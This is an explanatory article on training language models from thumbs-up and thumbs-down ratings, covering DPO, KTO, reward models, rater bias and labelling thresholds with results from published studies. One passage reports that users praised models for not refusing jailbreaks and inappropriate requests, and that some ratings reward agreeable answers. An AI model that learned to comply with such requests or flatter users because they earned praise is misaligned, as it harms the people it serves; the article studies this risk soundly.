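# Training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

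## What rated data looks like and how models are trained on it

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some companies use the clicks to train later models. Each click is a rating, which is a judgement of one response on its own. Scores from 1 to 5 and emoji reactions such as hearts are also ratings. Researchers designed the best-known methods for training language models on human judgement around comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Much of the difficulty of training on ratings comes from this difference in the data.

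### Two kinds of record

Here is one rating, as a training program would receive it, next to one comparison:

| Rating record | Comparison record |
|---|---|
| Prompt: "What color is the sky?" | Prompt: "What color is the sky?" |
| Response: "It is green." | Chosen response: "It is blue." |
| Label: thumbs-down | Rejected response: "It is green." |

Both are lightly adapted from Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for TRL, an open-source library for training language models. TRL calls rated data "unpaired preference" and labels it True or False.

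The rating shows that someone disliked "It is green.", but not what answer they would have liked. The comparison shows which of two answers someone preferred, though both may have been bad. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense. It was only better than the alternative shown, and sometimes both were wrong.

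Comparisons can be turned into ratings mechanically. A function in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* splits each comparison in two and labels the chosen response True and the rejected one False, so two comparisons become four ratings. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) converted its data this way and called the underlying assumption naive. I agree, because a response that narrowly loses a comparison may still be perfectly good. Hugging Face's table lists only "N/A" for converting ratings to comparisons, since a single rating has no second response to complete the pair.

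Real records are longer than these. A user usually rates one response in the middle of a conversation, and everything before that response counts as the prompt. Some interfaces also let users rate a whole conversation. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin that allows both. A thumbs-down on a conversation with ten exchanges doesn't show which of the ten responses the user disliked.

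### Why products mostly collect ratings

A chatbot user normally sees one answer. To collect a comparison, the company has to generate a second answer, show both, and ask the user to make a choice they hadn't planned to make. Companies sometimes do this: Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen with two answers side by side, and the public website Arena exists for such comparisons. But he lists positive or negative ratings of single responses among the most common techniques for models in everyday use.

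A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes the user one click and costs the company almost nothing. Comparisons from paid annotators cost far more. Lambert outlines a six-week contract at about $500,000 and treats it as one of the smaller ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe yes-or-no ratings as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons.

Rating a response can also let a company train on more text than the user may expect. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for business products. Anthropic does not train on those chats by default, but if a user rates a response, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training.

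### From probabilities to an implied reward

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt *x*, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a response *y* yields the probability of the whole response, written π(y | x). Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning they go on to prompts with good responses attached, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is for each example

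```
fine-tuning loss = −log π(y | x)
```

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the good response approaches one.

A team with rated data could fine-tune only on the responses that got a thumbs-up. This would leave the thumbs-down responses unused, because the fine-tuning loss only raises the probability of the examples it is given.

Methods that use both kinds of verdict typically begin with two copies of the fine-tuned model. The copy that training changes is the policy, π. The other stays frozen and serves as the reference model, π_ref. Comparing their probabilities for the same response gives the implied reward:

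```
h(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )
```

Suppose the reference model gives "It is green." a probability of 0.02 and the policy, after some training, gives it 0.01. The implied reward is log(0.01/0.02), or about −0.69. If the policy had given it 0.04 instead, the implied reward would be about +0.69. This number measures how far training has moved the policy towards or away from a response, and it is calculated from the two probabilities without a human score or a separate reward model. If training on ratings works, the implied reward should rise for responses that people liked and fall for those they disliked.

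### Learning from comparisons

The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number for how good the response is, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

```
P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )
```

y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the prompt *x*, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

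Developers train a reward model to estimate the hidden reward. They usually take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the model until the Bradley-Terry formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy that training is looking for is the one with the largest value of

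```
average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The average is taken over prompts and the policy's own responses to them, and r is now the reward model's estimate. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from the reference model. It equals the average implied reward of the policy's responses. The positive number β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

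The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It involves several models at once and a great deal of text generation during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, with comparisons as data, developers can leave out both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and divides by a normalising sum, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the policy:

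```
r(x, y) = β · h(x, y) + β · log Z(x)
```

where h is the implied reward of the best policy. Z(x) is a sum over every response that could possibly follow the prompt, far too many to add up, and for a single response the equation is therefore of little practical use. For two responses to one prompt it is very useful. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same number for both, and it vanishes when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that developers can compute:

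```
DPO loss = −log σ( β · h(x, chosen) − β · h(x, rejected) )
```

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the implied rewards still rank in the wrong order have the strongest effect on the update. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* notes that the gap between the two responses typically widens more because the rejected one becomes less probable than because the chosen one becomes more probable.

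### Why a lone thumbs-down does not fit

The rating record in the table doesn't contain enough information to compute a DPO loss. The thumbs-down makes "It is green." the rejected response, and its implied reward is easy to calculate. But the formula also requires a chosen response to the same prompt, and the record doesn't have one.

If the developers simply deleted the missing term, they would be treating an implied reward of zero as the border between good and bad answers. The border need not lie there, because an implied reward measures how an answer compares with the other possible answers to the same prompt, while a thumb is supposed to measure whether the answer was good. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. If the rewards are 2 and 0, the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and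 their implied rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. If both answers improve, to rewards of 12 and 10, the best policy and the implied rewards stay the same, and only Z(x) changes. The weaker answer now has a reward of 10 and might well earn a thumbs-up from everyone who sees it, but its implied reward is still −1.43 because a better answer exists.

Using a liked response from another conversation doesn't help either. If one user gave a thumbs-up to a poem and another gave a thumbs-down to some tax advice, the two prompts have different values of Z(x), so the subtraction no longer removes them. The difference in reward then includes an unknown amount that depends only on the prompts.

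### Three routes for a rating

Developers can change the loss so that it accepts one response at a time, which means replacing the term for the second response. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses an estimated baseline called the reference point, while BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) treats the implied reward as the score of a classifier that separates good responses from bad. Both methods need each response to be labeled desirable or undesirable, so developers must use a threshold to convert scores from 1 to 5 into these labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO expecting that single verdicts would be a weaker signal than comparisons, but that having many of them could make up for it.

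Another option is to keep DPO and build the pairs it needs from rated responses. Each synthetic pair combines a well-rated response with a badly rated one, though nobody compared the two directly. Lambert describes a simple recipe from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores for several models' responses to each prompt. The recipe pairs the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Annotation projects can collect several responses per prompt, but products mostly can't, because each conversation takes its own course and the user rates one answer in it. Thumbs alone are therefore likely to yield few pairs of responses to the same prompt.

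The remaining route goes through a reward model, trained on ratings instead of comparisons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with a classifier that predicts whether a response will get a heart. The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy. If the classifier gives a response the probability *p* of being liked, then

```
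classifier loss = −log p         if the user liked the response
                  −log(1 − p)    if not
```

This method doesn't need a second response for comparison. The classifier scores each response on its own, and reinforcement learning uses that score directly, without computing Z(x). However, the method requires an extra model and the slow cycle of generating and scoring responses that DPO was meant to remove.

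Reinforcement learning has another theoretical advantage when users rate some kinds of answers more highly than others. They may well give more hearts to poems than to tax advice, and a classifier will learn that preference. But Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the best policy, so this preference does no harm in itself. The classifier still has to learn what makes one poem better than another, largely from ratings of different poems that different people asked for.

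Whichever route the data takes, training treats the label as a fact about the response, and how safe that is depends on who gave the label. An annotator is paid to apply written guidelines. A user volunteers a rating for their own reasons, and Han and colleagues describe such feedback as sparse, often binary and occasionally adversarial. User feedback can also be purely personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe, then complains about the answer and only then mentions that it should be vegan. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example in a study of critical remarks typed into chats rather than thumbs ratings. A language model classified 47.9% of the remarks as ones that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer who checked 165 of the model's classifications agreed with 86.1%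 of them.

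## What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down measures

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down measures the quality of a response only indirectly. It depends on whether the user bothers to rate, whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one, and where they draw the line between the two. It may also reflect something other than quality, such as the user's taste.

### Who rates

Most users don't click either button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of conversations between 372 users and Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. The users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of the conversations contain a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates between 0.5% and 5% for products in use.

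Low rates would only make the data scarce if the people who click felt the same about the answers as the people who don't. Suppose a share *q* of users are satisfied with a response, a satisfied user clicks with probability *a*, and a dissatisfied one with probability *b*. Then

```
share of thumbs-up among all clicks = q·a / ( q·a + (1 − q)·b )
```

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* simulates a setting in which 62.5% of responses are good and dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to rate a response as satisfied ones. These figures imply that 36% of ratings would be thumbs-up if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate, and 14% if they were ten times as likely. The simulation assumes the factor of ten, which was not measured in a product.

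A constant distortion matters less for training than one that varies. If dissatisfied users click three times as often as satisfied ones for every response, all the scores fall but the responses keep their order. If the ratio varies only by prompt, the answers to any one prompt still keep their order. The order can change when the ratio depends on the answer. Suppose two answers to the same question each satisfy half of the users. The first is dull, and its dissatisfied readers click as often as its satisfied ones, so it gets 50% thumbs-up. The second is irritating, and its dissatisfied readers click ten times as often as its satisfied ones, so it gets 9%. A classifier trained on the clicks would rank the dull answer far above the irritating one, although both satisfied the same number of people.

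A missing rating is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) discusses this problem for actions such as copying an answer. People with a factual question often copy an answer they like, but people who are just chatting rarely copy anything, even when they are satisfied. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as bad would therefore underrate casual conversation. Counting every answer without a thumbs-up as disliked has the same flaw.

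### Whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one

Some of the most direct evidence comes from machine translation. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a title saw the English original and a request to rate the translation out of five stars. They left 148,000 ratings on about 69,000 titles. Half of the titles had five stars, so the ratings skewed towards praise, whereas the simulation above assumes a skew towards complaint.

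Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles again. The correlation between their average scores and the shoppers' was −0.05, effectively zero. One title for a packet of bean seeds had one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. But the annotators also hardly agreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so their scores were a poor standard for judging the shoppers' ratings. Three other annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with a given shopper's rating. They accepted 42.3% of the 2,000 ratings they saw, mostly the high ones.

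The training experiment doesn't depend on the annotators' scores. Kreutzer and colleagues started with a translation model that scored 28.38 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained it to favour translations in proportion to their stars, and its score fell to 28.19. Training with randomised stars also gave 28.19, so the model had learned no more from the real ratings than from random ones.

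Fine-tuning only on the five-star translations did much better, at 34.35, but a random selection of the same size reached 34.16, and using every translation regardless of its stars reached 34.47. The model gained from seeing product titles, and the stars added nothing. A team that keeps only its thumbs-up responses and sees an improvement could easily credit the ratings by mistake. Training on a random sample of the same size is a simple way to check.

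The eBay shoppers had no instructions, and Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that some were rating the photo, the product or their experience with the purchase. Chatbot users are sometimes better able to judge what they are rating. A programmer, for example, can run the code before clicking. But someone who asks about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer has less to go on, much like the shoppers.

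### Where people draw the line

The failure at eBay led to a second study on how to collect judgements reliable enough to learn from. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students who knew German and English. Sixteen of them scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs. Some items appeared twice to test whether people judged them the same way both times.

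Agreement between raters was almost the same for scores and comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons. Many people expect comparisons to be more reliable because choosing the better of two things seems easier than putting a number on one, and the students did find comparing slightly easier. Raters agreed with themselves somewhat more when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant.

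Part of the disagreement over scores came from habit. One rater's 3 may be another's 4. With enough scores from each person, a simple correction removes this:

```
standardised score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation
```

If one rater gives three translations 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, their standardised scores are identical. Standardising the scores raised agreement (alpha) from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the eight raters who were most consistent with themselves raised it to 0.51. A similar filter for comparisons left five raters, with an alpha of 0.39.

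Neither repair is easy to apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who rates one answer a month has no meaningful average, and products don't normally show people the same answer twice to check whether their ratings change. A rating also doesn't show how good an answer must be to get a thumbs-up from that user. A strict user may give a thumbs-down to an answer that a lenient user would give a thumbs-up, even if both think it is fairly good.

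Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on the two kinds of judgement and used them to improve a translation model. Its BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the standardised scores and to 27.8 with the comparisons. So judging one response at a time can produce useful data. Careful scores for 800 translations helped, although 148,000 star ratings from shoppers had not. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), which looks back on both studies, lists the eBay logs as a case where noise may have prevented learning completely.

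### The same answers, rated and compared

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, the response with the higher score should also win the comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. Thirteen annotators scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs. Combining three people's judgements for each item gave these results, as percentages of all pairs:

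| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 wins | Comparison: response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores equal** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Response 1 scored higher** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **Response 2 scored higher** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Scores and comparisons led to the same verdict for 40.6% of the pairs. About 33% would have matched by chance, given how common each verdict was.

Most of the mismatches behind the 59.4% figure involve a tie on one side, so the disagreement is less severe than the figure suggests. Reversals, where the response with the higher score lost the comparison, make up 14.2% of all pairs, but a third of the pairs for which both methods produced a winner. Pairs with conflicting verdicts also tended to have closer scores, so many of the conflicts were about small differences.

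Some of the disagreement between scores and comparisons arises because different people did the two tasks, and people often disagree even when they answer the same question. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. But different annotators can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks and its scores and comparisons conflicted for 58% of some 42,000 pairs. The annotators' comments suggest that people also attend to different things. In one case, those comparing preferred a response for its dense content, while those scoring marked it down for that density and for ignoring the instructions.

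Whether people compare responses or score them also affects which reward model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen responses with an older OpenAI model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores. A test that uses only comparisons may therefore understate what a model has learned from ratings.

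Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are likely to produce many more ties than a seven-point scale. About 80% of the Alpaca responses scored above 4. If annotators had given all of these a thumbs-up, both responses in most pairs would have been approved, and the ratings would not have shown which was better.

### What the user is reacting to

Even a user who can judge an answer's quality may be rating something else. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the praise and complaints that users typed during chats in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people test models against each other, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising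 the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. Training on such praise as if it were a thumbs-up would reward the model for complying.

The effect was small and explained only part of the pattern. The WildChat prompts that led to praise were the best written on average, which is consistent with users thanking the model for a good answer to a demanding question. Refusals explained few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of the responses in every group. Other users thank an agent even though it failed the task, or like an answer because it agrees with them.

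Ratings also reflect personal taste, as with the user who wanted the pasta to be vegan. A developer can read a typed comment like that and set it aside, but a thumbs-down from the same user looks the same as one for a recipe that leaves out the pasta.

### The dispute over feedback from conversations

People disagree about whether feedback this noisy is worth training on. Most of the recent evidence concerns typed remarks, which contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but some of the experiments reduce the remarks to positive or negative.

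Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini find praise and complaints in chats from LMSYS and WildChat. They then trained two older open models on the responses that had drawn this feedback, using KTO, which doesn't require pairs of responses. Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers judged by GPT-4, stayed at 6.09 after training on LMSYS and rose to 6.15 after training on WildChat. On WildBench, which has harder questions from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral-7B started much lower and improved, clearly with WildChat (from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench) and less with LMSYS.

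Some of the noise in this experiment came from the detector, GPT-4o-mini. On conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it marked as feedback was actually feedback. Thumbs ratings don't need a detector, so they would not have this error.

They also tested whether the text of a complaint helped. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer when given the complaint and another from the original prompt alone. A reward model rated the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of cases, or 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint. This suggested that the complaints didn't help much.

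Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the complaints do help and that the automatic judges miss the improvement. To get known errors, they took 500 difficult prompts with answers from OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash add errors to each answer in four ways: by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing the logic. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users is missing its condition, so it deletes all users. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error, as a user might. The researchers also collected 1,000 real complaints from public chats, keeping those that seemed to apply to everyone.

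Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column below covers only cases in which only the revision made with the complaint passed the first check.

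| Answers | Revised by | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately spoiled | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Deliberately spoiled | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

The judge chose the original answer at least 96% of the time over a spoiled copy that differed only in the error. It did worse when the answers also differed in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and they think the judge was rewarding polish. This weakens Liu and colleagues' case, which rests on their reward model's preferences. It has little effect on the KTO result, because the drops in WildBench scores came from scoring answers to new questions.

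The results on spoiled answers are more convincing, partly because the error is known. When people checked a sample of the automatic verdicts on whether an answer was fixed, Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 for spoiled answers but only 0.24 for real conversations. That undermines the last two rows of the table, including the 34%, because the same verdicts decided which answers counted as fixed. The test also favors revisions written to satisfy a complaint, because it measures whether they satisfy it, and a real complaint can be mistaken.

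In the version of the experiment closest to a thumbs-down, the complaint was only that the answer was wrong. After this complaint, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% of 400 spoiled answers and Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5%, gains of 3.4 and 10.3 percentage points over no feedback. These gains were about a third of those from a complaint that explained the fix. For answers with cause and effect swapped, Gemini did slightly worse after the bare complaint. All the complaints in the experiment were true, whereas a real thumbs-down may be mistaken.

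Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only the revision of answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not train a model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did, using about 14,000 WildChat conversations from a curated collection. Their method looks at each token of the old response and asks how much more or less probable it becomes once the model has read the user's next message:

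```
signal for a token = log( π(token | conversation, next message) / π(token | conversation) )
```

In both cases the model also sees the part of the response before that token. Training then makes tokens with a positive signal more probable and tokens with a negative signal less probable. If a user asks for "YES or NO only" after getting a full sentence, training can keep the "YES" and make the words after it less probable. Qwen3-8B improved on all the reported benchmarks. For example, its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers win comparisons. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding prompts.

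These gains suggest that models can learn from user feedback even though it is noisy. But the method depends on what the user wrote. A thumbs-down on the same answer would not show whether the model should change the "YES" or the words that followed it.

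## Deciding which ratings count as good and which as bad

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings already have the two-label form that KTO and BCO need. For scores from 1 to 5, developers have to choose a threshold that sorts them into desirable, undesirable and sometimes discarded. They also have to decide what to do with the many responses that nobody rated.

### A fixed cut

Suppose a team has collected 10,000 ratings: 500 ones, 700 twos, 1,800 threes, 3,000 fours and 4,000 fives. Four simple rules produce these labels:

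| Rule | Desirable | Undesirable | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and above is good | 8,800 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 4 and above is good | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 4 and above is good, threes dropped | 7,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Only 5 is good | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

For the same ratings, the cutoff between good and bad determines which label is rarer. If ratings of 3 and above count as desirable, there are about seven desirable responses for every undesirable one, but if only 5s count, most responses are undesirable. Class weights can compensate for this imbalance during training, but they can't correct a wrong label.

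A fixed cutoff treats all scores on the same side alike. If 4 and above counts as good, a 3 gets the same label as a 1 and the opposite label from a 4. Threes then make up 60% of the undesirable responses, so the model mostly learns to avoid answers that people found middling. That is reasonable if users give a 3 to answers that disappointed them. If they give it to answers that were fine but unremarkable, the team is training the model to avoid acceptable answers.

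A fixed cutoff between good and bad ratings assumes that a 4 means the same thing from every user and on every topic. Developers who doubt this can compare each score with other scores instead.

### Cuts relative to other scores

Cutting at the median is meant to label the higher-scoring half of the responses desirable and the other half undesirable, but with only five possible scores, ties at the median often make the split uneven. In the example, the median is 4, and 3,000 responses have that score. The split is 7,000 desirable to 3,000 undesirable if fours count as desirable, 4,000 to 6,000 if they count as undesirable, and 4,000 to 3,000 if the team drops them. The median works better for averages of several annotators' scores, because fewer of those are tied.

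A median cut labels about half of the responses desirable and the rest undesirable, however good the model is. This can be useful when the model is good, since a team that wants to improve it still needs some examples to train it away from. But if the model is bad, about half of its bad answers are labeled desirable, and training makes them more probable.

Splitting ratings at each rater's own average corrects for differences in strictness. If one user rates four answers 5, 5, 5 and 4, the average is 4.75 and the answer rated 4 is labeled undesirable. If another gives 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the answer rated 3 is labeled desirable. These labels are right only if both users saw equally good answers. The students who scored translations for Kreutzer and colleagues all worked on the same 800 items, so differences between their averages mostly reflected differences between the students.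 Users of a product ask their own questions, so the second user may have had a hard task that the model kept getting wrong, and the answer rated 3 may have been the least bad of four failures.

Many users also leave only one rating, which always equals their own average and so gets no label. A common statistical remedy is to pull each user's average towards everyone's:

```
adjusted average = ( n · user's average + k · overall average ) / ( n + k )
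```

*n* is the number of ratings the user has left, and *k* sets how many ratings it takes before the user's own average outweighs the overall average, which is 3.93 in the example. With *k* = 5, a user whose only rating is a 5 has an adjusted average of 4.11, so the 5 counts as desirable. As the user leaves more ratings, the adjusted average moves towards their own average.

Comparing each thumbs rating with the user's average can't change its label. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the average for a user who has given both is between 0 and 1, so every thumbs-up is above it and every thumbs-down is below. Only the distance from the average varies between users. A thumbs-down from someone who approves of 90% of answers is 0.9 below their average, while one from someone who approves of 10% is 0.1 below. A team could use these distances as weights, but couldn't use them to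 identify which thumbs-down ratings went to fairly good answers.

Annotation projects that collect several responses to each prompt can also label a response by comparing its score with the others for that prompt. Suppose annotators give four poems 5, 5, 4 and 4, and four answers to a tax question 3, 3, 2 and 1. A fixed cutoff of 4 labels every poem desirable and every tax answer undesirable, so the model learns nothing about which tax answers were better. The difference in scores between the two prompts would be harmless in reinforcement learning on the scores themselves, but with a fixed cutoff it determines every label.

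If the cutoff is each prompt's average, two poems and two tax answers count as desirable. This suits the implied reward, which is also relative to the prompt. But "desirable" then only means better than the alternatives, so if all four tax answers repeat the same false claim, two of them still count as desirable. Most products have only one rated answer per prompt, so they can't use this rule. They could use each topic's average instead, which would remove the gap between poems and tax advice but not between easy and hard tax questions.

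### Dropping the middle scores

Another option is to keep only the scores that leave little doubt. In the example, dropping the threes removes 18% of the data. The rule assumes that middle scores are the least reliable. Bansal and colleagues' study gives this some support, since scores and comparisons conflicted more often when the scores were close. The rule skews the training data when middling answers cluster on one kind of prompt. If the model usually earns a 3 on legal questions, dropping the threes removes most of the legal questions from training.

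Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, tested a strict version of this rule. They had Mistral-7B write four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B then scored every answer from 1 to 10, with one copy judging helpfulness, another factuality and the third conciseness. An answer was desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and undesirable if all were at most 4. The researchers discarded the rest, along with answers whose three scores varied too much. A fourth copy of Qwen3-8B looked for flaws and could take up to 0.15 off the scores, so an answer with a 7 could miss the threshold for desirable.

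Only 3.45% of the answers survived, 951 of them desirable and 920 undesirable. Yao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on these with KTO, then repeated the training with looser and stricter selection. MT-Bench, the 80-question test, gave these results:

| Share of answers kept | Examples | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 7.41 |
| 100% | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| About 20% | 10,847 | 7.15 |
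| About 10% | 5,424 | 7.20 |
| About 5% | 2,712 | 7.25 |
| 3.45% | 1,871 | 7.50 |
| About 1% | 542 | 7.18 |

Scores rose slowly as the selection got stricter, jumped at the default setting and fell again when too few examples remained. Every setting except the default left the model worse than it was before training.

Without the deductions for flaws, 172 more answers pass, and the score drops from 7.50 to 7.24. A difference that large is hard to explain, because when Yao and colleagues used a different model as the evaluator, more than a quarter of the selected examples changed and the score fell by only 0.05. The check on varying scores is also puzzling, because it supposedly cuts the examples from 4,297 to 1,871. Three scores that are all between 7 and 10, or all between 1 and 4, can fail that check only if they are about as far apart as the range allows, such as 7, 7 and 10, and more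 than half of the answers would need scores spread that widely.

A more modest comparison is better evidence about the cuts themselves. Yao and colleagues trained a model on 1,871 answers drawn at random from those that passed the cuts at 7 and 4, without the check on varying scores, and it scored 7.20. A model trained on 1,871 answers drawn at random from the whole pool scored 7.10. Model scores varied by about 0.1 between training runs, so dropping the middling answers helped a little at best. Even this is uncertain, because the paper doesn't explain how middling answers were labeled when they were included.

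The results may also not carry over to human ratings. The AI evaluators' scores cluster around 5.5, so cutoffs at 7 and 4 keep only the highest and lowest scores, while in the example of 10,000 ratings, 70% of the scores are 4 or 5 out of 5. The default setting did not help a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 7.85 before training and 7.80 after.

The choice of scoring criteria also matters. Mistral-7B's score on the maths questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have penalised long derivations. If an answer must meet every criterion to count as good, a correct proof judged too long can't be used as a good example.

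### Keeping the whole scale

Developers who train a reward model don't have to reduce the scores to two labels. They can use ordinal regression, which learns several cuts at once. In its standard form, the model gives each response a reward r(x, y) and learns a cut for each step on the scale:

```
P( score is at least k ) = σ( r(x, y) − cut for k )
```

On a four-level scale with cuts at −2, 0 and 2, a response with a reward of 1 has a 95% chance of reaching at least level 2, a 73% chance of reaching at least level 3 and a 27% chance of reaching level 4. A 3 counts as better than a 2 and worse than a 4, so nobody has to decide whether it is good. The levels don't have to be evenly spaced, because the model learns where the cuts lie.

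Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used ordinal regression on 186,000 responses from real chats, labeled by how the user reacted. They still discarded neutral and ambiguous reactions, so training on an ordered scale doesn't rule out dropping the middle. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, make a similar argument about comparisons, pointing out that forcing people to name a winner throws away ties and finer differences.

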